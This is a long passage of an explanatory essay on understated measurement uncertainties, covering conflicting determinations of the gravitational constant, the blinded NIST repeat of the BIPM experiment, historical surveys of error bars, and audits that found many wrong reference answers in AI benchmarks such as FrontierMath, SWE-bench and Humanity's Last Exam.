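CODATA instead chooses its multiplier, the expansion factor, so that no result lies more than two of its own enlarged uncertainties from the mean. In the example, JILA-18 is 7.4 of its original uncertainties away, so the factor would be about 3.7 and the uncertainty of the mean 0.00033, roughly half of what the Birge ratio gives. Both answers are defensible, so neither should be given too much weight.

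The two rules nearly agree when applied to all 16 inputs. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculated a chi-squared of 195.7 for 15 degrees of freedom before the uncertainties were expanded, which gives a Birge ratio of 3.6. The most discordant result, BIPM-14, lay 7.75 of its own uncertainties from the mean. Expanding the uncertainties by a factor of 3.9 brings that just under 2 and lowers chi-squared to 12.9 and the Birge ratio to 0.93. Multiplying the weighted mean's uncertainty of about 0.00004 by the same factor gives the published 0.00015.

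A single experiment thus set the size of the factor, although its stated uncertainty gives it only about 6 per cent of the weight. The disagreement clearly isn't confined to one laboratory, because when Kumar left BIPM-14 out, the Birge ratio fell only to 3.1. The mean moved from 6.674300 to 6.674227, a shift of about half the published uncertainty.

The two most influential inputs, which supply nearly half the weight, are measurements that one Chinese group published together. Johnston (2018), in *Gravitational-constant mystery deepens with new precision measurements*, reported that they differ significantly. The values, 6.674184(78) and 6.674484(77), are about 2.7 combined uncertainties apart. Six of the 16 inputs contribute less than 1 per cent each. CODATA dropped inputs that weak in some earlier adjustments but kept these, according to NIST, because the data disagreed so much and it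 wanted the value to reflect all of them.

Rothleitner and Schlamminger call the missing part of such error estimates "dark uncertainty". Experimenters can list only the effects they know about. The University of Washington's 2000 result had the smallest stated uncertainty of its day, but according to *Recent measurements of the gravitational constant as a function of time* (2015), it needed a small correction because the team had not considered a small mass at the top of the fibre.

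### Repeating the BIPM experiment

The BIPM result was an obvious one to check. BIPM obtained 6.67559(27) from its first balance in 2001 and 6.67554(16) from a rebuilt one, published in 2013 and corrected in 2014. The two values agreed closely but were well above most other laboratories' values (*Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance*, conference abstract). In 2016 BIPM shipped the second balance to NIST in Maryland, where a team led by Stephan Schlamminger spent ten years repeating the experiment.

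Four cylinders sit on a rotating carousel. Inside it, four smaller ones stand on a disk that hangs from a copper-beryllium strip about as thick as a human hair. The team rotated the outer cylinders to reverse the direction of the twist and measured G by both the free-deflection and servo methods. Scientific American's *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* reports that the team rewrote the control software and replaced the original hanging disk with one whose top and bottom were exactly parallel. The team also ran the experiment with copper masses and then with sapphire ones to find out whether the material made a difference.

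Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer the result towards BIPM's. Experimenters look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with others, as PTB did with its silicon spheres. Each correction may be sound, but when they stop looking depends on the result. Rothleitner and Schlamminger mention "intellectual phase locking", a term for how measurements of other constants have clustered around earlier results.

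To prevent this, a colleague, Patrick Abbott, used a method metrologists call blinding. He subtracted a secret number from the measured masses of some of the cylinders and put the number in an envelope. The team could still compare runs and look for faults but, because G is calculated from those masses, could not tell how close its result was to BIPM's value.

*Determination of the Gravitational Constant Using a BIPM Balance* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2022) announced that the team expected to present a result at a conference that year. Schlamminger called off the unblinding at the last minute because he realised he had overlooked an effect related to air pressure. Even a good vacuum chamber contains a little gas. Schlamminger told The Debrief (*Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*) that when one part of the chamber is slightly warmer than another, this gas can exert a small torque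 on the disk, an effect nobody had described before. The envelope was still closed, so he could not know whether correcting for the effect would move the result closer to BIPM's or further away.

He opened the envelope on 11 July 2024, during a talk at a conference in Colorado. According to NIST, he needed a large negative number to get the result he expected, and at first he was relieved to find one. Later that day he realised that the number was too large, which put his value of G well below BIPM's.

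People who recheck an AI answer key could use the same precaution. Annotators who can see the existing answers may accept them too readily, or look for errors only where a model they favour has lost marks. A project manager could hide the key and the models' outputs until the annotators have recorded their own answers.

### The published result

The team published its result in *Metrologia* in April 2026, giving G as 6.67387. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the standard uncertainty as 0.00038, or 57 ppm. NIST's press release puts the result 0.0235 per cent below BIPM's, which would fit a BIPM value of about 6.67544. But CODATA lists BIPM-14 as 6.67554, which makes the gap 0.00167, or 0.025 per cent. Using CODATA's listed value, the two results are about four combined standard uncertainties apart. The new result is only about one combined standard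 uncertainty below CODATA's recommended value.

In May 2026, the abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) on NIST's publications page still gave a different value, 6.67366(20), and a gap of 0.0281 per cent from BIPM's result. It is probably from an earlier draft. If so, the analysts raised their value by 0.00021 and almost doubled its uncertainty before publication. They must have done so after the unblinding, because the abstract already included the gap, which nobody could have calculated while the envelope was closed. This doesn't suggest bad faith, and the change may well be an improvement, but the blinding protected only the work done before July 2024.

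The larger uncertainty partly reflects disagreement within the experiment. Kumar reproduces the four values that the team obtained, with their relative uncertainties.

| Masses | Servo | Free deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6.673642 (23 ppm) | 6.674021 (30 ppm) |
| Sapphire | 6.672637 (38 ppm) | 6.673636 (94 ppm) |

The copper and sapphire servo values differ by 0.015 per cent, more than half the gap between NIST and BIPM, although NIST described the copper and sapphire results as "virtually identical", which they are by everyday standards. For the four values, Kumar calculates a chi-squared of 25, with 3 degrees of freedom, and a Birge ratio of 2.9, which is not much smaller than the ratio for the whole history of G, even though one team measured all four with the same balance.

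Schlamminger's team fitted a statistical model with a separate effect for each combination of material and method, rather than simply averaging the four numbers, and the published value lies above three of them. The team also added a dark uncertainty to cover the scatter. In a passage that Starts With a Bang quotes, it explains that its total uncertainty is larger than BIPM's because it accounted more completely for systematic limits, and that its measurements were no worse. This seems right. With the smaller uncertainty in the draft abstract, the gap to BIPM would have been about seven combined standard uncertainties, and most of the drop to four comes from the team's increase in its stated uncertainty.

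### What a repeat with the same balance can show

The repeat is good evidence that at least one of the two results has a larger error than its stated uncertainty suggests. It also makes the agreement between BIPM's 2001 and 2014 values weaker evidence that they are right. Those values differed by only 0.00005, but they came from the same laboratory, and the second balance was a rebuild of the first. When another team used the second balance in another building, the result changed by more than 30 times that amount.

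It can't show which team was right. The teams differed in their software, disk, vacuum and laboratory temperatures, and any of these might be responsible. Schlamminger told The Debrief that the gas torque probably doesn't account for the whole difference, but he could only estimate its effect at BIPM because he knew little about the pressure and temperature gradients there. According to Starts With a Bang, an error of one micrometre in a distance changes the measured value of G by over a dozen ppm, so a distance error would have to be nearly 20 micrometres to explain the gap by itself.

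Repeating a measurement also can't reveal a fault that travels with the apparatus, just as comparing platinum cylinders couldn't reveal a drift they shared. BIPM's value would therefore have remained in some doubt even if the Maryland result had agreed with it. The disagreement is more informative, because a permanent flaw in the balance should have produced a high value in Maryland too, unless one of the modifications removed the flaw.

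Small, obscure experimental effects are a more likely cause of the disagreement than a misunderstanding of gravity, given how many such effects experimenters have already found. In *A new experiment deepens the mystery over gravitational constant, Big G*, Hunt reports that Schlamminger and two metrologists from outside the team all thought it unlikely that physicists have misunderstood gravity.

### What the enlarged uncertainty leaves out

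Users need the expansion factor of 3.9 to judge how far to trust the recommended value. But the factor would be the same if one experiment had a gross error, if several had moderate ones, or if every team had overlooked a different small effect. Multiplying all the uncertainties by the same factor assumes that every team was equally overconfident. Kumar compared this with three other ways of widening the error bars, such as adding a fixed amount to each. Proportional widening fitted best, though not by enough to rule out the others. If every uncertainty, including NIST's, is about three times too small, a disagreement at least as large as the new NIST result's would arise by chance 38 per cent of the time. The new result therefore fits the old pattern of disagreement, whose cause remains unknown.

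Weighting by stated uncertainty also favours confident teams. If CODATA had added the NIST result to the other 16 at its published uncertainty, the result would have received about 1 per cent of the weight and lowered the mean by about 0.000004. BIPM-14 has a smaller stated uncertainty, so it would have kept more than five times as much weight as the NIST experiment, which failed to reproduce it.

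The same would happen to an AI answer key if its makers pooled experts' answers, weighting each by the expert's confidence. If three chemists gave incompatible values for a reaction rate, a wide error bar in the key would give people good reason not to mark a model wrong for a small difference. But somebody would have to read the chemists' working to learn whether the question was ambiguous or one chemist had made a mistake.

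Finding the cause of an error usually means changing something and seeing how the error responds. Kumar could do this with the NIST data because the sapphire masses are less than half as dense as the copper ones. In all four matched comparisons he examined, free deflection gave a larger torque than servo. The lighter sapphire masses reduced the gravitational torque from about 31,000 to 14,000 piconewton metres. If one method had a calibration error, the difference between the methods should have shrunk in proportion, but it stayed at about 1.9 piconewton metres.

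A constant extra torque therefore fits better than a calibration error, though the comparison uses four data points from one apparatus and assumes that their errors are independent. The gas effect is of similar size, about 1.4 piconewton metres, but Kumar doesn't treat this as evidence that gas is the cause. He proposes moving the field masses to several distances. If the extra torque is constant, halving the gravitational torque should double the percentage difference between the two methods, whereas a calibration error should leave the percentage unchanged.

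## How often published uncertainties were too small

Understated uncertainties may not be limited to quantities as hard to measure as the gravitational constant, G. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden (1961), a statistical consultant at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), wrote that when two laboratories measured the same constant, the difference was "almost always a large multiple" of the error either had stated. He thought the stated errors had no more to do with the real ones than "the neatness of the laboratory" did. Since then, several researchers have gone back through old results and counted how often the stated uncertainties were too small.

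### The surprise index

Physicists keep remeasuring the same quantities with improved equipment, so old measurements can be checked against better ones. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared old values of constants and particle properties with later, more accurate ones. Their surprise index is the share of later values that fall outside the old 98 per cent interval. For a normal, bell-shaped curve, that interval extends 2.3 standard uncertainties either side of the old value. If the old uncertainties were right, the index would be 2 per cent.

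Of 306 estimates of particle properties, about 21 (7 per cent) were surprisingly far off, where 6 should have been, according to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias. In seven smaller sets, of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ran from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14. In a set of 14, a single bad estimate is enough for 7 per cent, but bad luck can't explain 57. Volunteers in psychology experiments did about as badly when they had to give ranges for known quantities, such as the distance between two places. Their share ran from 5 to 50 per cent, according to *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), part of a draft report from the US Climate Change Science Program.

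The speed of light is a clean example because its modern value, 299,792.458 km/s, is exact. In Henrion and Fischhoff's chart, which CCSP redraws, the error bar on the recommended value, one standard uncertainty either side, excluded the modern figure for about 25 years early in the twentieth century. This is weaker evidence of understated uncertainty than it seems. A correctly sized error bar of that width excludes the true value about one time in three, and successive recommended values probably drew on many of the same experiments, so 25 years of misses may reflect only one or two mistakes. The results for the 98 per cent intervals are stronger evidence.

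*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) applied a similar method to more data. Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, paired each quantity's earliest measurement with its most recent and divided the change by the old uncertainty. In 1961, for example, the recommended electron mass was 0.510976(7) MeV/c², a unit particle physicists use for mass. By 1990 it was 0.51099906(15), a rise of 3.3 times the old uncertainty.

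He kept only pairs in which the new uncertainty was at least four times smaller than the old one. To exclude blunders, he also dropped any value that had moved by ten old uncertainties or more. That left 340 pairs from particle physics, nuclear physics and neutron scattering. Depending on the field, 15 to 30 per cent of the values had moved by more than two old uncertainties, compared with the 5 per cent predicted by a normal curve. About 5 per cent had moved by more than four, roughly 700 times the predicted share. Because he had removed the largest errors, these figures probably understate the problem.

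At a former uranium plant in Fernald, Ohio, lawyers preparing for a court case asked for repeat measurements of soil samples. In about 200 pairs of these routine measurements, the two results disagreed roughly as often as the nuclear physics data did.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found no sign that uncertainty estimates for the lifetime of a free neutron had become more realistic over time. The measured values converged over the years, but the stated uncertainties shrank about as fast, so the errors stayed as large relative to them. Many errors were more than twice the stated uncertainty. Shlyakhter proposed correcting for this with a safety factor taken from the historical record. On his fit to the physical measurements, an interval has to extend 3.8 stated uncertainties either way, rather than 1.96, to have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true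 value.

### Comparing every pair

Both surveys treat the later value as the truth, although it is also an estimate. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) avoids this by comparing every measurement of a quantity with every other. Bailey, a physicist at the University of Toronto, collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured independently at least five times. He expressed the gap between each pair of measurements in combined standard uncertainties, as with the BIPM and Zurich values of G. A quantity with 100 measurements has 110 times as many pairs as one with ten, so he weighted the pairs to make the first quantity count only ten times as much.

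| Data | Quantities | Pairs more than 2 apart | Pairs more than 5 apart | Gap that covers 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 617 | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| – of which formal comparisons of national standards | 372 | 23% | 6.2% | 5.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 1,437 | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 864 | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medicine | 310 | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
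| Fundamental constants | 7 | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Normal curve | – | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

If the errors followed a normal curve, about one pair in 1.7 million would differ by more than five combined uncertainties. In practice, at least one pair in fifty did. After many false alarms, particle physicists already require five standard deviations before they announce a discovery. Bailey's last column suggests that this rule, which seems very strict in theory, gives roughly the one-in-twenty error rate that other scientists expect from two standard deviations.

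Statisticians call distributions like these heavy-tailed because extreme results are much more common than the middle of the curve would suggest. Bailey still found that researchers judge the typical size of their errors fairly accurately, and that physicists' uncertainties are, if anything, slightly too wide for ordinary results.

A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose the stated uncertainty is right in nine comparisons out of ten and five times too small in the tenth. Then 11 per cent of gaps exceed two stated uncertainties and 3 per cent exceed five, fairly close to the particle-physics figures. Doubling every stated uncertainty would make the nine sound results needlessly vague. It would also leave about 0.5 per cent of gaps beyond five of the enlarged uncertainties, still thousands of times too many. The same objection applies to CODATA's expansion factor for G.

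### Whether the surveyed quantities are typical

Shlyakhter's rule about the new uncertainty largely addresses the worry that later values are only estimates. If the new uncertainty is correctly estimated and a quarter of the old one, it widens the expected spread by about 3 per cent, too little to matter. If it was understated, the new experimenters were overconfident too, and some of the discrepancy is their fault rather than the old experimenters'.

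Selection is a harder problem, because people who write about overconfidence may pick notorious constants, and laboratories may keep remeasuring a quantity because the results conflict. G accounts for 89 of the 320 measurements in Bailey's set of constants. When he removed it, the tail became much lighter but was still about as heavy as in particle physics and medicine, so G is an extreme case of a common problem. Quantities with at least ten measurements had tails similar to the rest, which suggests that remeasuring troublesome quantities did not create the heavy tails.

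The heaviest tails came from comparisons between laboratories, where participants measure a shared sample without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Journals may prefer startling results, but these comparisons don't select for them. Bailey also points out that selective publication of honest results could hardly produce a five-sigma error, because editors would have to reject millions of studies for each one they printed. Some of the disagreements between laboratories came from carelessness, as when one laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram and the right answer was about 31.

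If anything, all these counts are too low. When old and new experiments share a fault, their results agree, and a survey of disagreements can't detect it. This makes Bailey's most encouraging result hard to interpret. For physical standards such as mass and length, six leading national laboratories disagreed by more than five combined uncertainties only about 0.1 per cent of the time, though that is still a thousand times what a normal distribution predicts. These laboratories exchange information and share methods, which makes agreement easier to reach than accuracy. When the same six analysed chemicals, such as mercury in salmon, the distribution of their disagreements had tails nearly as heavy as those of other laboratories.

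### How the errors got through

Many of the large errors came from faults nobody had thought to look for. Bailey gives several examples. At CERN, physicists measuring the mass of a particle called the Z boson did not know that nearby electric trains were leaking current through their collider's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnetic field. At NIST, a ring that held radioactive samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years and made several half-life measurements wrong. PTB took eight years to discover that its value of the gravitational constant, G, was far too high because of a plausible but wrong assumption about an electrostatic device.

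Experimenters look for such faults by changing the conditions and seeing whether the result changes. They usually catch a fault that is large compared with their stated uncertainty, but only if one of the things they change affects it. In Bailey's model of this process, if faults become rarer in proportion to their size, the observed tails correspond to only two or three independent checks per experiment. Even careful experimenters can have so few because most of their checks share the same apparatus, theory and staff.

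Compilers can worsen the problem by discarding results that don't fit. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) describes the first systematic list of constants, which the Berkeley physicist Raymond Birge drew up in 1929. Birge had three good results for the speed of light: Michelson's 299,796 ± 4 km/s, Rosa and Dorsey's 299,790 ± 10, and Mercier's 299,700 ± 30. (These are probable errors, each about two-thirds of a standard uncertainty.) He left out Mercier's result because he doubted the theory behind the experiment, which used electrical waves on copper wires. Rosa and Dorsey's result carried little weight beside Michelson's, so he adopted Michelson's figure.

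Birge was right to drop Mercier's result, which was 92 km/s too low, while Michelson's was only 3.5 km/s too high. But dropping it also removed the only sign of a problem. The three results together have a Birge ratio of about 1.5, meaning that they scatter about 50% more than their uncertainties imply. Without Mercier's, the ratio drops to 0.4, meaning that the other two agree more closely than their uncertainties imply. A compiler who does this for dozens of constants ends up with a table much more consistent than the experiments behind it. Taylor, Parker and Langenberg, who compiled an influential list in 1969, acknowledged this. Grégis quotes them describing the surviving data as "highly expurgated" and warning that the confidence such data inspire "is not justified".

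Experimenters may also drift towards the accepted value because they search harder for mistakes when a result looks wrong. The usual example is Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge from the motion of charged oil drops. Henrion and Fischhoff report that his 1912 result was wrong by 0.6 per cent, or three standard deviations, because he relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. A commenter on Overcoming Bias cites the physicist Richard Feynman's explanation of the slow correction, from his lecture "Cargo Cult Science". Feynman said that later experimenters looked for faults in results well above Millikan's but checked results close to his less carefully.

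Bailey found some support for drift. Physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, while medical ones show no such effect. But he adds that shared methods could produce the same pattern. In Millikan's case, shared methods seem enough to explain it, since an honest experimenter who repeated the oil-drop work with the same figure for viscosity would have got roughly the same wrong answer. Compilers also helped keep the accepted value in place. Grégis quotes the physicists Bearden and Thomsen, who recalled in 1957 that their colleagues had long treated Millikan's experiment as the most reliable source for the charge. That habit would have preserved the value even if everyone else was candid. Feynman's story may still be true, but the numbers alone can't establish it, and blinding, which prevents drift, would not have corrected the viscosity.

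Henrion and Fischhoff describe a less famous but more troubling case, involving a number that measures a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter in certain particle decays. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody could find the reason in the experimental procedures.

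### Bender, Taylor and the purpose of an error bar

In August 1970, physicists at a conference at the National Bureau of Standards debated whether to abolish the adjustments that produce recommended values. Grégis reconstructs the argument between two of them, Peter Bender and Barry Taylor. Both knew that published uncertainties tended to be too small, and Taylor said that this had been "the rule rather than the exception".

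Bender, an astrophysicist, wanted to keep the adjustments but change how compilers handled conflicts. When two results disagree, either may be wrong, or both teams may have understated their uncertainties. Compilers made a yes-or-no choice, then calculated the published uncertainty ignoring the chance that they had chosen wrongly. Bender proposed giving each possibility a probability and averaging over all of them.

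Suppose two experiments give 10.0 and 10.8, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.1. A compiler who trusts the lower result publishes 10.0(1). Under Bender's scheme, the compiler might put a 60 per cent chance on 10.0 being right, 20 per cent on 10.8, and 20 per cent on both teams having been overconfident, in which case the best guess is 10.4 with an uncertainty of about 0.4. Averaging over these three possibilities gives 10.24 with a standard uncertainty of 0.38. If the true value turns out to be 10.5, the published 10.0(1) is off by five standard uncertainties, compared with about 0.7 for Bender's figure.

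Bender argued that most users want the values that a careful specialist thinks are closest to the truth, with a fair estimate of how far off they might be. They have no time to read the original papers, and a specialist who hides a known doubt from them has failed at the main part of the job.

Taylor thought Bender had mistaken the purpose of the exercise. He called the recommended values "the least important result" of an adjustment. In his view, an adjustment mattered because it forced physicists to examine one another's experiments, find errors and test their theories for consistency. He called expanding the uncertainties "an admission of defeat" because it treated all the data as bad and threw away information. In the example, suppose a third team measures 10.5(1). If the published value is 10.0(1), the new result differs from it by 3.5 combined uncertainties, and somebody will look for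 the cause. But if the published value is 10.24(38), the two appear to agree, and the mistake in one of the first two experiments may go unnoticed.

Cohen and DuMond had made the same case in 1965, when they asked for whom an overestimated error was "safe". They thought it protected the experimenter's reputation but could hide a discrepancy that pointed to new physics. Taylor did not claim that his own values were safe, and compared them to a cutting tool for workers who knew they needed to take care.

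Taylor held that most other people never use the last few digits, and that those who need them will go to the original articles. This was probably fair to the small community of precision physicists in 1970, but it works less well for a user who has to act on a number now. Grégis mentions people testing drinking water for poison or judging the strength of an aircraft wing, who gain nothing from knowing that science will correct the figure in ten years. Bender's policy suits them better than Taylor's, which suits researchers who can trace a discrepancy to its source and can tolerate being wrong in the meantime.

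Bender's policy doesn't fully protect those same users, because it widens an uncertainty only when results visibly conflict. The six pre-1973 measurements agreed, so his method would have left their average with a narrow error bar.

Grégis judged in 2018 that CODATA's general policy was still close to Taylor's. But for G and, before 2019, for the Planck constant, CODATA kept conflicting results and expanded their uncertainties, which is closer to what Bender wanted. It also lists the individual measurements with their original uncertainties, so researchers can still see the conflict. The expanded uncertainty gives some protection to engineers who read only the recommended value.

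The makers of an AI test also have to serve both kinds of reader. A researcher looking for errors in an answer key benefits most from exact answers that anyone can challenge. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems needs to know how much errors in the key could have shifted their scores. One commenter on Overcoming Bias proposed a compromise for physics, which was to publish the calculated interval alongside the past surprise index of similar intervals. For an answer key, this would mean stating how many errors later audits found in similar keys. That record would help check the makers' own error estimates, which can also be too low, as Epoch AI's was for its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

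## Audits of AI test sets: how many reference answers were wrong

In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show, and in other sets that researchers commonly use to test AI systems. On average they found errors in a few per cent of the labels. Most people can check a label like that by looking at the photograph. Test makers have since moved on to questions that only specialists can answer, and in several of these newer sets auditors have put the reference error rate at a quarter or more. (The reference error rate is the share of items whose designated ground truth is wrong or whose question has no single right answer.)

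### FrontierMath: from 1 in 20 to 42 per cent

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. The research group Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced it in *FrontierMath* and reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. Second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, a rate they compared to ImageNet's.

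On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), and a month later Epoch AI released a corrected version. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. These are 42 per cent of the original 350 problems, about eight times the early estimate.

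A small sample is unlikely to explain the gap between the early reviewers' error rate of 1 in 20 and the figure of 42 per cent. The announcement gives no sample size, but the smallest sample that yields exactly 1 in 20 is 20 problems. One error in 20 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 25 per cent, so a sample that small could not have ruled out an error rate several times higher than the one reported. With five errors in 100, the interval would run from 1.6 to 11 per cent. Neither interval includes 42 per cent. If 42 per cent of the problems had been visibly faulty, a sample of 20 would have contained one error or none only about once in 3,500 tries.

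The two reviews seem to have counted much the same faults as errors. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI put its original estimate at 7 per cent, using a broad definition that covered fatal ambiguities in the question and faults in the answer key or in the script that checks answers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults corrected in 2026 as "small but critical". The early sample came from an older version of the set, before Epoch AI had finished adding problems. But the hardest problems, in an expansion set called Tier 4, don't account for the increase. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems there (38 per cent) and 128 of the other 300 (43 per cent).

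The remaining explanation is the reviewers' limited ability to see the errors. A mathematician who reads a worked solution can miss a slip that they would find only by spending a day solving the problem independently. Models could not help in 2024. None could solve more than 2 per cent of the problems, so a model's disagreement with the key was not evidence of an error. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the corrected Tiers 1–3. When a model that strong keeps reaching a different answer from the key, the key is worth checking. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the evidence better than sample size or definitions do. If it is right, a larger sample in 2024 would have narrowed the interval without correcting the estimate.

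The low estimate affected at least one conclusion. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that 57 per cent of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once by some model, and guessed that repeated attempts would raise this to at most 70 per cent. Allowing 10 per cent for errors, which it called conservative, it concluded that about 20 per cent of the problems were probably out of reach of current models. Faults are now known in 43 per cent of the problems, so the 20 per cent figure is no longer supported. The remaining 57 per cent or so matches the share that models had already solved, but this is partly coincidence, since a model can still give the expected answer to a badly worded question.

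### Coding tests that reject working programs

SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair real software. It pairs each bug report or feature request, drawn from 12 open-source projects, with the tests that accompanied the programmers' own solution. The model gets the report or request and the code but not the tests, and it succeeds only if every test passes.

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the faulty problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

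In 49 of those, the tests required details that were not in the report. One test for pylint, a program that checks code for mistakes, imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests checked features beyond those in the report. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three, because the original programmer fixed all three at once. The remaining seven had various other faults.

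The 59.4 per cent error rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to the whole set. OpenAI chose them because o3 struggled with them, and a faulty test is one reason a model may struggle. The 82 faulty problems make up 16 per cent of the full 500. If the engineers judged correctly, that is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362. If 5 per cent of those were faulty too, the overall rate would be 20 per cent.

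Three reviewers checked each problem and still missed many faults. A test that is too strict is hard to spot because it looks reasonable next to the repair its writer had in mind. The fault shows up when someone writes a different, correct repair and the test rejects it. By 2026 OpenAI had 64 attempts at each problem to examine, which the first reviewers did not have.

OpenAI then recommended a newer test set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated these further, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the set). In a parallel review with five engineers per task, the count was 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI settled on an estimate of roughly 30 per cent and withdrew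 its recommendation.

The reported pass rate of leading models on this set had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A model that scores 80.3 per cent has passed 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56.

Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little to catch an incomplete repair. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of the set, about 69 tasks, which is too few to account for all 105. In the others, the models' repairs must have met requirements that the instructions left out or got wrong. The models could have guessed well, followed the conventions of the surrounding code, or reproduced the original repair from their training data.

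A model may pass a faulty task because it has memorized the solution. In the earlier audit, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems from SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Such a pass counts towards the score and doesn't reveal that the task is faulty.

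### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions and rejected any that leading models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the organisers choose the final set.

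Rejecting the questions that models get right tends to preserve wrong answers in the key. If a question's author has made a mistake, a model that answers correctly won't match the key, so the question looks difficult and passes the filter. Suppose each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question, 5 per cent had wrong keys, and all of those passed. Then 3,500 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 27 per cent, would have wrong keys. The 5 per cent is invented for illustration, and the reviewers presumably caught some of the mistakes. But they were not well placed to catch most of them, because their instructions did not require them to check an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

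FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, found puzzling answers when it tested its agents on HLE. In July 2025 it reported that 29 ± 3.7 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted directly with published research. One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The reference answer was oganesson. Physicists have only ever made five atoms of it, and chemists expect it to be a solid.

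HLE's organisers responded by checking biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and found that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18 per cent. The figure rose to 25 per cent when they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to. FutureHouse's ± 3.7 covers chance variation in its result but not the choice of rule for calling an answer wrong, which moved the organisers' figure by seven points.

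Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole set in *HLE-Verified*, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain, for instance because experts disagreed or the answer depended on an unstated convention. A revision does not necessarily mean that the answer was wrong, because they judged the question, the final answer and the author's explanation separately. The explanations were by far the worst of the three. Among the mathematics questions that they did not accept at the first stage, 66 per cent of the explanations were invalid, compared with 37 per cent of the final answers. A faulty explanation doesn't affect a model's score, because grading uses only the final answer.

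Many of the faults in the questions concerned notation. In computer science, 95 per cent of the question faults were formatting errors that obscured the meaning. The faults in the final answers were more serious. Depending on the subject, between 71 and 97 per cent of these were wrong answers, and the rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had a fault that could matter. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on the text-only questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer, and by 9.95 points on all the text-only questions. If the unchanged questions contributed nothing to the rise, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.0 of the total, or 26 per cent. The same calculation gives 26 per cent for four of the other six models in the table, and 24 and 29 per cent for the remaining two. So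 about a quarter of the questions probably had a fault in the wording or the answer, close to what FutureHouse found in chemistry and biology. The uncertain questions are another 28 per cent of the set, and some of those must be faulty too.

Some corrections are debatable. One question concerned a technique in which one language model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the share of the draft that the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because hardware rounds the two calculations differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but the original answer may have been right for a real machine. The question didn't specify whether it was about the theory or a real machine, so the measurand was undefined.

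### What auditors miss when they study only failures

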